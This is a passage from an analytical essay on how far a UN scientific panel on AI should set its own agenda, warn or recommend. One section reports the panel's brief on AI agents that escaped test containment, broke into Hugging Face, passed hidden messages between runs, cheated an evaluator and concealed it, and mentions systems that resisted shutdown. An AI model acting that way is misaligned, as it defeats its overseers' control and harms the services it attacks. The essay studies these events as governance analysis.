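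The UN panel has no formal power to limit governments to the measures it mentions. But an option can be unavailable in practice if nobody in a ministry knows about it. Uganda's delegate told the co-chairs in June that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Morocco's delegate said that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies creating it. A ministry in that position might read about one way of containing AI agents and know of no other, so the panel can most easily steer the governments that most need its advice.

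### What the model leaves out

The example has only one subject, so raising it doesn't displace another. Suppose instead that the Dialogue has time for either AI agents or child safety. On agents, discussion would move policy from 2 to 5, a gain of 3 points for the median government. On child safety, current policy is at 1 and the median government wants 6, so it would gain 5 points. If the panel's warning leads the Dialogue to choose agents, the median government gains 3 points instead of 5. It does better than with no discussion, but worse than if the panel had kept quiet and governments had chosen child safety.

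This is a better argument for waiting to be asked than anything in the basic model. But it assumes that a point of strictness is worth the same on both subjects, and that governments know which gap is larger. They may well know this for harms they already see, such as job losses, but are less likely to know it for a technical risk that has just appeared.

In the model, each government's preferences are also fixed, but a warning is often meant to change them. Suppose a brief on escaping agents persuades the median government to want 7 instead of 5. An open debate then produces 7, so the panel has changed policy without restricting any options. The resulting policy is the same whether the brief informed the government accurately or manipulated it by exaggerating the danger. Whether a brief describes a break-in as a technical failure or as corporate negligence can also change what governments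 want.

Real policies also differ in more ways than strictness. A country may want tough rules on chatbots for children and light rules on AI in factories. When policies differ in several ways, usually no policy beats every other in a majority vote, and the order in which governments consider proposals can decide the result. Whoever sets that order then has more power than in the simple example. But UN members do not vote on a common AI policy. Each government decides for itself, which limits how much any single proposal can influence them all.

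### How much control governments sought

The developing countries wanted a larger role for governments than they got, but they did not ask for exclusive control over the panel's questions. Their *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq delivered on 19 February, proposed a structure like that of the IPCC, the climate panel. Government representatives would sit in a plenary, member states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would staff the working groups. The Dialogue "can, but not necessarily must," contribute to the panel's research agenda. On 14 March, the G77 argued that balancing political legitimacy and scientific credibility required clearly defined roles for states and experts.

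A plenary like the IPCC's would have given governments more power than that cautious wording about the Dialogue suggests. Oweke explains that governments help define the questions that the climate and biodiversity panels examine, and they approve the summaries for policymakers. So the G77's proposal could have gone well beyond the loose link for administrative and governance guidance that he describes.

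The bloc's February list of possible subjects indicates what governments might have asked for. It had five entries under opportunities, two under governance and only one under risks, "potential risks of emerging systems". The list was not meant to be complete, and the risks entry is broad enough to include escaping agents. But a panel that divided its time according to the list would have spent most of it on development and access.

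The other side in the negotiations wanted the panel to keep its distance from governments. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, the EU said it had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Ten months later, the EU suggested nine subjects for briefs, so a government that rejects control over the panel may still want to influence it. Civil society groups were wary of companies as well as governments, and called for strong safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance" in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025).

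The G77 joined the consensus in August but declared that its flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". It wanted the panel and the Dialogue to continue under "a strong intergovernmental framework", and it could seek this again when the Assembly reviews the Compact.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise during the negotiations in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms. The council would approve the UN Secretary-General's slate of experts, any budget and the annual report. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote to the report, and two-thirds of the council could change its wording. Morse, Trager and Lall believed this indirect political influence would make countries more likely to find the panel's work relevant.

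If all 40 members voted, a two-thirds majority would require 27 votes, so 14 governments could block the whole report. The council would have much less power over the choice of subjects. It could request a special report between the regular ones, but the chair of the relevant working group would decide whether to write it. The working groups could also publish special reports as preliminary drafts without the council's approval. Governments would have shaped the broad subjects only once, by naming four working groups in the founding resolution: capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development.

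So Morse and colleagues gave governments more control over the answers than over the questions. Advocates of waiting to be asked would want the reverse. They would have governments pick the subject and leave the wording to the scientists, because ministers are entitled to decide what matters but have no special ability to judge what the evidence shows.

### The appointment vote and the American objection

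Governments exercised their most direct control over the panel when they appointed its members on 12 February 2026. The United States requested a recorded vote and registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The US representative cited sovereignty and called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition.

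The American objection would apply equally to a panel that answered only the Assembly's questions, because that panel would still be a UN body assessing AI. The objection is therefore not a demand that governments choose the panel's subjects. The United States also had not requested a vote when the Assembly created the panel six months earlier, although at the same meeting it requested one on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

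The panel won broad support. The 117 governments in favour, about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members, included Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, but 72 members cast no recorded vote. The supporters had agreed to the list of experts, and the resolution lets those experts choose the subjects of their briefs. Advocates of an independent panel can fairly say that the governments knowingly delegated this power.

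The vote was a weak check on particular experts, though, because delegates had to accept or reject all 40 names together. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, which included managing a leading state-owned bank. He could not reject one person, so he abstained on the whole list. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the Secretary-General made a single proposal, and governments that wanted a panel had little choice but to accept it.

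Britain's delegate suggested a more useful check, urging the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. In June, Britain also asked how the panel would prioritise its research questions over its three-year mandate, but the co-chairs didn't answer during the session.

### Members' ties to companies and governments

The choice of subject is more worrying if the people making it have something to gain. Four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, and Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. Oweke notes that some members' employers have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their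 staff.

Four people cannot force their views on a group of 40. Bengio told the Assembly that no member can veto the majority view, and that dissenters may have their disagreement stated at the end of a report. But a conflict of interest is harder to detect in the choice of subjects than in the findings. If a member plays down evidence of harm, other scientists can compare the report with the studies, but outsiders have no text to check if the member persuades colleagues to leave a subject until next year.

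Industry can also influence the panel without any member's involvement. Oweke writes that companies fund much of AI research, which steers it towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. A panel that is only allowed to synthesise existing studies will therefore have more to report on the subjects that companies have funded. Barring industry employees from the panel would not remove this influence, which is an example of Pamuk's point about earlier choices.

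The EU imposed a stricter rule for its own panel. The European Commission (2025) required candidates to show that they were independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, both when they applied and throughout their term. An employee of Microsoft or Google DeepMind would presumably be ineligible. Under such a rule, the experts may know less about what the companies are building. Morse and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding people with current industry ties from the main expert committee but allowing up to three in each working group of 15 to 20.

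Governments chose to make candidates for the UN panel disclose their conflicts of interest. In the second revision of the draft resolution, the UN General Assembly only "encourages" candidates to do so, but in the adopted text it "requires" them to. Appointed members must also keep their disclosures up to date, though the text does not require anyone to publish them.

A week after the panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that they had found no published declarations of individual members' interests, which was one of their main complaints. The panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of the funding. They contrasted this with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health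 Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

They also complain that the report focuses on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. This emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The critics do not doubt those members' integrity, but they object that readers can't tell whether the emphasis came from careful judgment or from who happened to be on the panel, because the panel has not published an account of how it ranked its subjects.

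Ressa described the panel's safeguards to the Assembly in June, after the EU asked how they worked in practice. She listed continuing disclosure of conflicts of interest, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. When a concern about influence arises, she said, "we're very transparent about it among the panel". These measures may well help members resist pressure, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

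Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it selects priorities, and to set up a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They do not ask for governments to take over the choice of subjects. They are equally concerned about independence from states, and propose pooled funding so that no government's money supports a particular publication. Their criticism therefore counts against unexplained choices by experts, but gives little support to a rule that experts should wait for governments to ask.

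### Awkward questions that governments avoid

The main objection to letting governments set the questions is that they then control the agenda, and can keep a subject out of the panel's reports by never asking about it. This fits what Bachrach and Baratz described better than an unrequested warning from the panel does, because the people in power are keeping a threatening issue out of the discussion.

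Governments excluded military AI, a large subject, from the UN panel's work before the panel had any members. They may have had good reasons, since much of the evidence is secret and other UN meetings discuss autonomous weapons. But the exclusion also suits the governments that are developing military AI. At the June exchange, Russia's delegate reminded the co-chairs to respect it, and Bengio confirmed that the report did not cover military applications.

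Elected politicians avoid questions too. In 1996 the US Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention funds to advocate gun control. Congress also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on firearms research. The agency funded very little firearms research for the next two decades, although Congress had not forbidden it.

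Defenders of government control can reply that politicians answer to voters, who can remove a minister for ignoring a subject. The American case gives this some support. After the 2018 elections changed the majority in the House of Representatives, Congress set aside $25 million for research on gun violence. But the correction took 23 years, and it happened only because people knew what Congress had done. Voters are unlikely to punish a government for failing to ask about a technical risk they have never heard of.

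The reply is weaker still at the UN, because many member governments do not face competitive elections. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in its *Democracy Report 2025*. If the panel had to wait for governments' questions, every government would have a say over its subjects, including those whose citizens cannot remove them. Even in a democracy, voters are far removed from the questions put to the panel. Few voters in the G77's member countries could have known which questions Uruguay's delegate asked on their behalf in June.

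Governments could have the right to add questions but not to exclude the panel's own. The G77's wording of February 2025 would have allowed this, and the biodiversity panel already takes requests from governments. This would meet much of the complaint that experts alone decide what matters, and no government could prevent a warning by declining to ask for it. However, governments' requests would still compete with the panel's own questions for time. The UN panel's part-time members published two briefs in their first ten months. At that rate, the EU's nine suggestions alone would take almost four years, longer than the members' three-year term.

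## The case for volunteering findings and warnings but no recommendations

The UN panel's members already choose their own subjects, report the evidence and warn of possible harms, but leave the response to governments. People who defend this approach accept much of the case for government control. They agree that politicians have a better claim than scientists to decide what to give up for safety, but argue that politicians can only make that decision about dangers they have heard of.

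In the voting example, the median government did best when the panel raised a subject and left the options open. A panel that sticks to findings and warnings tries to do the same. It also avoids disputes that its members' training cannot settle. Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the 40 members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues, according to UN Transcripts. They were agreeing about evidence, and if they had also had to agree on how much economic growth to risk for the sake of caution, they would probably have bargained as diplomats do.

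### How to signal urgency without prescribing

A panel that makes no recommendations has a problem when its evidence seems to call for action. The EU and Britain both raised this with the co-chairs on 19 June. The EU's delegate asked what the panel would do when its findings "clearly point towards a needed governance response", and how it would convey "that imperative" without overstepping its mandate. The delegate assumed that findings can point to a response on their own, but they rarely do. Evidence that AI agents escape from tests is a reason for stricter testing only if a government cares more about escapes than about the cost and delay of the tests.

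Bengio told both the G77 and the EU that the panel makes no recommendations for fear of being politicised. He said members had kept this line in mind throughout their work, but he did not explain how they would signal urgency. An hour later Britain's delegate asked nearly the same question, and neither co-chair returned to it.

Bengio said that when there are gaps in the evidence, governments that act early may guard against risks that never materialise, while those that wait for strong evidence may find themselves in trouble. The panel can help by describing the stakes, since some risks are much graver than others. Experts can convey urgency by saying how bad a harm would be, how fast it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and still leave governments to choose the response.

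Other delegates wanted the panel to keep to its limits. India's delegate asked for "strict adherence" to the mandate and wanted the panel to avoid prescribing policy. Switzerland's delegate said drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role. Russia's delegate expected a politically neutral report, but he also asked what steps the panel thought "should be taken to ensure human oversight" of AI, which is hard to answer without recommending something.

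France's delegate urged the experts not to be afraid of "sounding the warning bell". A panel can do that without prescribing a policy, so France's request is compatible with what India and Switzerland wanted. Uganda's delegate called the panel a "critical global early warning system", and Indonesia's referred to its "early warning nature", although the drafters had removed that function from the text in March 2025. No delegate objected to warnings as such, but delegates disagreed about recommendations, which the G77 and several of its members had asked for.

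Ressa's remarks show how thin the line is between warnings and recommendations. She told delegates that making policy was "your job". Then, according to the automatic transcript, she said, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". The software may have missed a "don't", which would fit better with what she had just said. Either way, she went on to tell governments what they must do. In her opening remarks, she had also said that the window to act was open, and added, "That is what we are asking you to do."

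Asking governments to act goes beyond a finding. It isn't a recommendation as defined earlier, because it doesn't name a particular measure, but a government that thinks its current rules are enough could reasonably disagree.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first brief

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, tested this policy on a real event. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including one it had not yet released, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). OpenAI had been testing, without the usual safeguards, how well the models could hack. The models got around their containment measures and moved through OpenAI's systems until they reached the internet.

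Porcaro (2026) notes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the known theft, of answers to a hacking test, was fairly harmless. He also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had breached several other public services.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used both companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for its brief. On its page about the brief, the panel describes a longer episode, from May to July, in which agents in OpenAI's training and evaluations exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

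The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

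The panel traces misaligned goals to the way developers train agents. Developers reward an agent for good results, so it may learn to collect the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also learn to interfere with the process that issues the reward, which they call reward tampering. More capable agents can make both problems worse, because they may be better at finding loopholes and concealing what they have done.

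The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It pointed out that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones. It also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This careful position stops short of the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. The panel rejected one argument for waiting but left the decision to governments.

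### Whether the brief contains a recommendation

The panel comes closest to telling governments what to do in its passages on safeguards and liability, several of which Tucker and colleagues quote in their critique. On safeguards, the panel states that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, and discusses "defence in depth", in which several layers of protection make up for each other's failures. This is at most a conditional recommendation, for readers who want to reduce the risk. The panel does not say whether a company or a government should provide the layers or pay for them.

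The panel presents liability as an option rather than a recommendation, giving its drawbacks along with its purpose. It describes civil lawsuits as an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of its costs. But a claimant may struggle to prove that an AI system caused the loss, courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and some losses would be too large for one company to cover. The panel also discusses how insurers could encourage companies to be careful.

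A finding about incidents is harder to classify. The panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough AI failures to identify every emerging pattern. Elsewhere in the brief, it reviews how industries such as aviation manage risk, and panel member Qinghua Lu mentions incident reporting as one practice. A reader who combines these points will conclude that countries ought to pool their reports. The panel does not say this, and a government could still object that its companies' failures are confidential. But experts can lead readers to a recommendation by choosing which findings and options to present together, even if every sentence is descriptive.

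The panel does not tell a government to take a particular action in any of these passages, so it kept to its rule. But the rule had a drawback for readers, because someone in a small ministry who wanted to know which of these practices to adopt first would not have found a ranking.

### From the brief to the headlines

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used blunter language in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release that accompanied the brief. The panel said the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", a word that does not appear in its web summary.

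Journalists used the stronger wording. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) followed the release closely. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) widened the claim from one model of safeguarding to all of AI safety. Only the UN's own news service, in a story that Global Issues carried, turned the warning into a call for action.

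| Published on the brief | Wording | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's web page | Reviews approaches "rather than issuing recommendations" | Findings and options |
| Panel's press release | The traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" | Warning |
| Xinhua headline | Traditional safeguards for AI agents "are unraveling" | Warning |
| The News International headline | AI safety is "unravelling" | Broader warning |
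| Global Issues headline | Panel "calls for stronger safeguards" | Recommendation, though an unspecific one |

These three news stories show that the panel's promise not to recommend covers only part of what reaches the public. They are all from one day, so they don't show how often reporters misread the panel. Few ministers will read the brief, and many more will see a headline. The panel can't edit the headlines, but it can hold its press releases to the same standard as its briefs.

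UN officials who are free to urge action make the confusion worse. *‘The science is here’* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the panel released its preliminary report in July. *UN Chief Calls for AI Pact to Prevent Rise of Killer Robots* (Del Valle, 2026) reports that he stepped up his calls for regulation in the week of the first brief. It makes sense for Guterres to urge action and for the panel not to, because only he holds a political office. But people who hear both messages from "the UN" may not know which came from the scientists.

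### Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September, two days after the brief came out, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. A photo caption in the article by Tucker and colleagues identifies him as the panel's co-chair but does not indicate whether he spoke, or on whose behalf.

The capacity in which Bengio attended matters because the Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain, and the Council deals mainly with war and other threats to peace. He was probably within the panel's mandate if he went to present the brief, which is about a break-in at a private company, but outside it if he gave the panel's views on autonomous weapons. The limit would not have applied if he attended as an individual scientist or as chair of the International AI Safety Report.

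The brief's subject is close to the limit of the panel's non-military mandate. In the press release, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security", the UN's term for states acting together against threats to peace. In June, Bengio had told the Assembly that criminals and terrorists could misuse AI's hacking skills. A panel can discuss those dangers without discussing military matters. But when its co-chair appears before the Security Council, governments that insisted on the limit, such as Russia, have reason to ask in what capacity he is there. The panel could avoid the question by announcing his capacity beforehand.

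### How the panel came to this subject

Nobody had asked for a brief on agents escaping control, but governments had asked for something close to it. On 19 June the EU asked how the panel would provide "rapid response assessments" between annual reports. The nine subjects it suggested included cybersecurity, malicious use of AI by non-state groups, and "recent developments in AI", which is broad enough to cover almost any incident. Ressa said members had discussed briefs on more specific subjects, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, as well as possible briefs on AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets.

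The panel's first two briefs cover none of the subjects she named, including the environment. The first came out exactly two months after OpenAI's disclosure, so the members must have set other work aside quickly. The second, on building AI capacity, is closer to what developing countries had asked for in June.

They were worried about control before the incident became public. Bengio told the Assembly in June that scientists did not yet know how to make AI systems follow instructions, and that he expected the panel to write much more about agents. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel said in its 1 July report that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

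This history could count for or against the panel. The members may have identified a danger before a real case arrived that was worth examining at once, or they may have already held a view and picked the case that best supported it. The dates fit both explanations. If the panel published a list of the incidents it had examined, that would help outsiders judge which is right.

### The critics' objection to the framing

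Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object to the brief's wording as well as its choice of case. The panel writes that "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", referring to a tool for storing software, without naming any company. The three critics argue that the technology did what its makers had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result.

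The panel had tried to forestall this complaint by explaining in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel doesn't keep to this usage. It compares the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning, a term from human psychology, and suggests that some agents willingly risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group, which the agents had called a "sacrifice". The critics hold that the agents' text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context, and does not reveal intentions.

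They are right that this language can shift blame from a company to its product. But the safety problem remains, because an agent that leaves a misleading record can thwart an audit whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. The panel could have reported that danger in plainer terms and named the company more often.

The two sides also agree on more than the dispute suggests. In its press release, the panel called the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident, which is close to the critics' explanation. The panel then described the possibility that training gives agents goals of their own as the graver concern. It gives more weight than its critics do to what future systems might do, and less to how companies behave now. The facts of this incident can't settle which deserves more attention.

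The critics' remedy is corporate liability, but legal writers disagree about whether current law is adequate. Porcaro thinks American law already has a suitable framework in its rules on ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which make people pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law needs three changes before it would hold AI companies liable for what their systems do. The panel therefore described an open question fairly when it listed the legal difficulties.

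If the panel had instead called liability the right answer, it would have made the kind of recommendation it has promised to avoid. The critics have a stronger case when they complain about how the panel divides its attention. The mandate doesn't prevent the panel from examining a company's failures of oversight as closely as the goals of the company's agents. A finding that a company took a week to notice a break-in by its own models is as factual as one about reward hacking, and it would point governments to different remedies.

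### Whether findings can be free of values

Bengio's defence of the panel's policy assumes that experts who avoid recommendations can also avoid value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued otherwise in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one have to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, he wrote, people should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

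A little arithmetic makes the point precise. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the cost of missing a real danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Warning is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which means:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose three panels look at the same evidence and all conclude that a danger has a 30% chance of being real. They differ only in how bad they think it would be to act on a false alarm compared with ignoring a real danger.

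| Cost of a missed danger | Lowest probability that justifies a warning | Does the panel warn at 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times that of a false alarm | 10% | Yes |
| The same as a false alarm | 50% | No |
| A quarter of that of a false alarm | 80% | No |

The panels agree about the science, but only one warns. They can't determine *M* and *F* by experiment, because the right values depend on whose losses count and how much. South Korea's delegate told the co-chairs in June that governments should neither stifle innovation nor wait for harm to happen. But with the evidence they have at any given time, experts can reduce the risk of one mistake only by increasing the risk of the other.

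The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let decision-makers weigh the consequences themselves. This would suit a panel that wants to leave values to governments. In the example, all three panels would publish "30%" and each minister would decide whether that was alarming.

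The UN panel has no such number to publish. It states in the brief that no reliable estimate exists for the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction. It therefore has to convey its concern in words, and a phrase such as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" already contains a judgment about how worried governments ought to be. Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's kind of reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% must first decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

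The panel's procedures also contain a judgment about errors. Ressa told the Assembly that the most contested findings need the most evidence and the most negotiation. In the formula's terms, the panel therefore acts as if false alarms were relatively harmful. That may be sensible for a new body that needs governments' trust, but governments had no part in that judgment about harm.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such decisions come up well before scientists reach a conclusion. In one of her cases, about the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which contained tumours. When a slide is ambiguous, calling it cancerous risks overregulating the chemical, and calling it healthy risks leaving people exposed. The dispute over the agents' written reasoning involves similar risks. If the panel wrongly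 takes an ambiguous passage as a sign of a concealed goal, governments may pursue a problem that doesn't exist, and if it wrongly dismisses the passage, they may miss a real one.

Even a definition can reflect values. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the reference to design in its AI Act. In its July 2026 report, the panel defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers. Salvaggio concludes that in trying to be neutral the panel engaged in politics, because its definition hides the people responsible for AI.

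The definition probably matters less than he suggests. He quotes a passage from the same report where the panel identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. A scientist could also reasonably define a technology by what it does, just as one can define an engine without mentioning its manufacturer. But legislators often copy definitions, and one that omits developers could make it slightly easier to write a law that omits them too.

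Climate assessors have faced this problem for longer. The IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant and policy-neutral, and never policy-prescriptive. Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argued in *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC* (2017) that relevance and neutrality are in tension. To be relevant, assessors have to select the findings that matter for decisions, and their selection makes some policies look more pressing than others. Bengio described the same kind of selection when he told the Assembly that the panel had tried to highlight "the elements that matter for policy decisions". The clause that sets the panel's core task requires it to be relevant and non-prescriptive but does not require it to be neutral, so the panel can comply without claiming a neutrality it could not achieve.

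Even if findings contain value judgments, one reason for the panel to stop short of recommendations is that they require larger ones. To warn about escaping agents, experts have to decide that missing the danger would be worse than raising a false alarm. To recommend a licensing system, they would also have to decide how much delay is acceptable, whether small companies should bear the same burden as large ones, and whether poor countries should wait longer for the technology.

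In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas also argued that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but must not take the place of evidence. By this standard, a panel may warn early because missing a catastrophe would be terrible, but it may not overstate a danger because its members want regulation, even if it never recommends anything.

Readers can check for this only if the experts explain how they weigh false alarms against missed dangers. In each brief, the panel could state how strong it thought the evidence had to be before it issued a warning, and why. A government that worries more about false alarms could then give the warning less weight without disputing the science.

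## The case for volunteering recommendations as well

A government that believes a warning about AI still has to decide how to respond, and many governments have few officials who could devise a response. Some people therefore want a scientific panel to recommend measures as well as report dangers, even when nobody has asked it to. Many governments asked for such recommendations in June 2026.

### The governments that wanted recommendations

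According to UN Transcripts, the G77 asked the UN panel's co-chairs for "concrete and actionable" recommendations on 19 June. It also asked what the panel would recommend to give countries fair access to technology and narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries.

Delegates kept asking for recommendations after Bengio had answered that the panel makes none. About an hour later China, now speaking for itself, said it hoped the report's recommendations would be "practical, effective, and actionable". The Philippines asked for "specific science-based and policy-relevant recommendations for developing countries". Kenya and Bangladesh also spoke as if recommendations were coming. The delegates may have been reading prepared statements, or using "recommendations" loosely to mean any helpful advice.

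These governments were asking for something that the word "non-prescriptive" appears to forbid. Their request could not widen the panel's mandate, which the Assembly had adopted without a vote and only the Assembly can change. The G77's 134 members make up more than two-thirds of the UN, so in principle they could pass a resolution deleting the word. But they would first have to agree among themselves, and India, which endorsed the bloc's statement, asked the panel in the same speech to avoid "policy prescription".

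The requests weaken the complaint that unelected experts would be forcing recommendations on governments that don't want them. That is a reason to change the mandate in 2027, but it doesn't entitle the panel to ignore the mandate now. Switzerland and other governments accepted a panel that would not prescribe, and they could fairly object if it started prescribing because others had asked.

### An earlier UN body that could recommend

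The UN has already had a group of AI experts with a mandate to make recommendations. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. Under its terms of reference, printed in its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it was to "undertake analysis and advance recommendations" on international governance, so its recommendations were requested.

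The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. It proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build countries' AI skills, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Its terms also invited detailed recommendations on a new international AI agency, but it chose not to propose one yet.

"Governing AI for Humanity", the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, proposed that the scientific panel publish an annual report, a quarterly digest of research on how AI could serve development goals, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, including new risks and "significant gaps in the governance landscape". Reporting a gap comes close to making a recommendation, because calling a missing rule a gap implies that the rule should exist. The UN General Assembly kept the extra reports, as thematic briefs, but did not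 mention gaps in governance.

Governments decided to create the panel and the Dialogue in the same month that the Advisory Body published its final report. They had already been negotiating the Global Digital Compact for months, so the timing is weak evidence that the recommendations persuaded them. However, the panel's *FAQ* says that the panel's creation builds on the Advisory Body's work.

The two bodies also differ in ways that make recommendations riskier for the panel. The Advisory Body's terms required members from governments, companies, civil society and universities, so it was partly a forum for interests. It also stopped work once it had reported, so a government that disliked its proposal for a global fund had no later findings from the same experts to distrust. The panel has to present evidence every year, and it needs governments to be willing to believe that evidence.

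### Why findings might not be enough

One argument for recommending is that scientists who study how AI systems fail also read the research on preventing failures. If that research shows that one measure works better than another, governments would benefit from knowing, and the panel could tell them with little extra work.

Research on which AI policies work is often missing. In its July report, the panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines and found that they are rarely tested for effectiveness, according to The Next Web (2026). The panel has discussed a brief on the effectiveness of governance instruments, which could eventually provide some of this knowledge. Until then, its members know much more about dangers than about remedies. Even good remedies need people to carry them out, and a scientist who understands how an AI agent deceives an evaluator may know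 nothing about managing an inspection agency.

A second argument is that governments need policy options before they can act on a finding, and many have nobody who can write them. The panel's members could do it. If they don't, ministries may rely on a company that wants to sell them something.

The Advisory Body gives some evidence for this. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, while seven rich countries had joined them all. These figures measure participation in diplomacy, not expertise, but countries outside such initiatives have fewer chances to learn from others. In June, Morocco's delegate asked the panel both to name the AI gap and to "tell us how to close it". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says in the United Nations' *Preliminary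 Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, a web page introducing the July report, that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

But a ministry that cannot turn findings into options will also struggle to judge whether a recommendation suits its country, and would have to trust the panel's judgment. In paragraph 9 of its resolution, the UN General Assembly encourages UN agencies to take account of the panel's work and "provide tailored assistance" to build countries' capacity. Agency staff who know a country can fit advice to it better than a 40-member panel writing for 193 governments, though the resolution gives the agencies no extra money for this.

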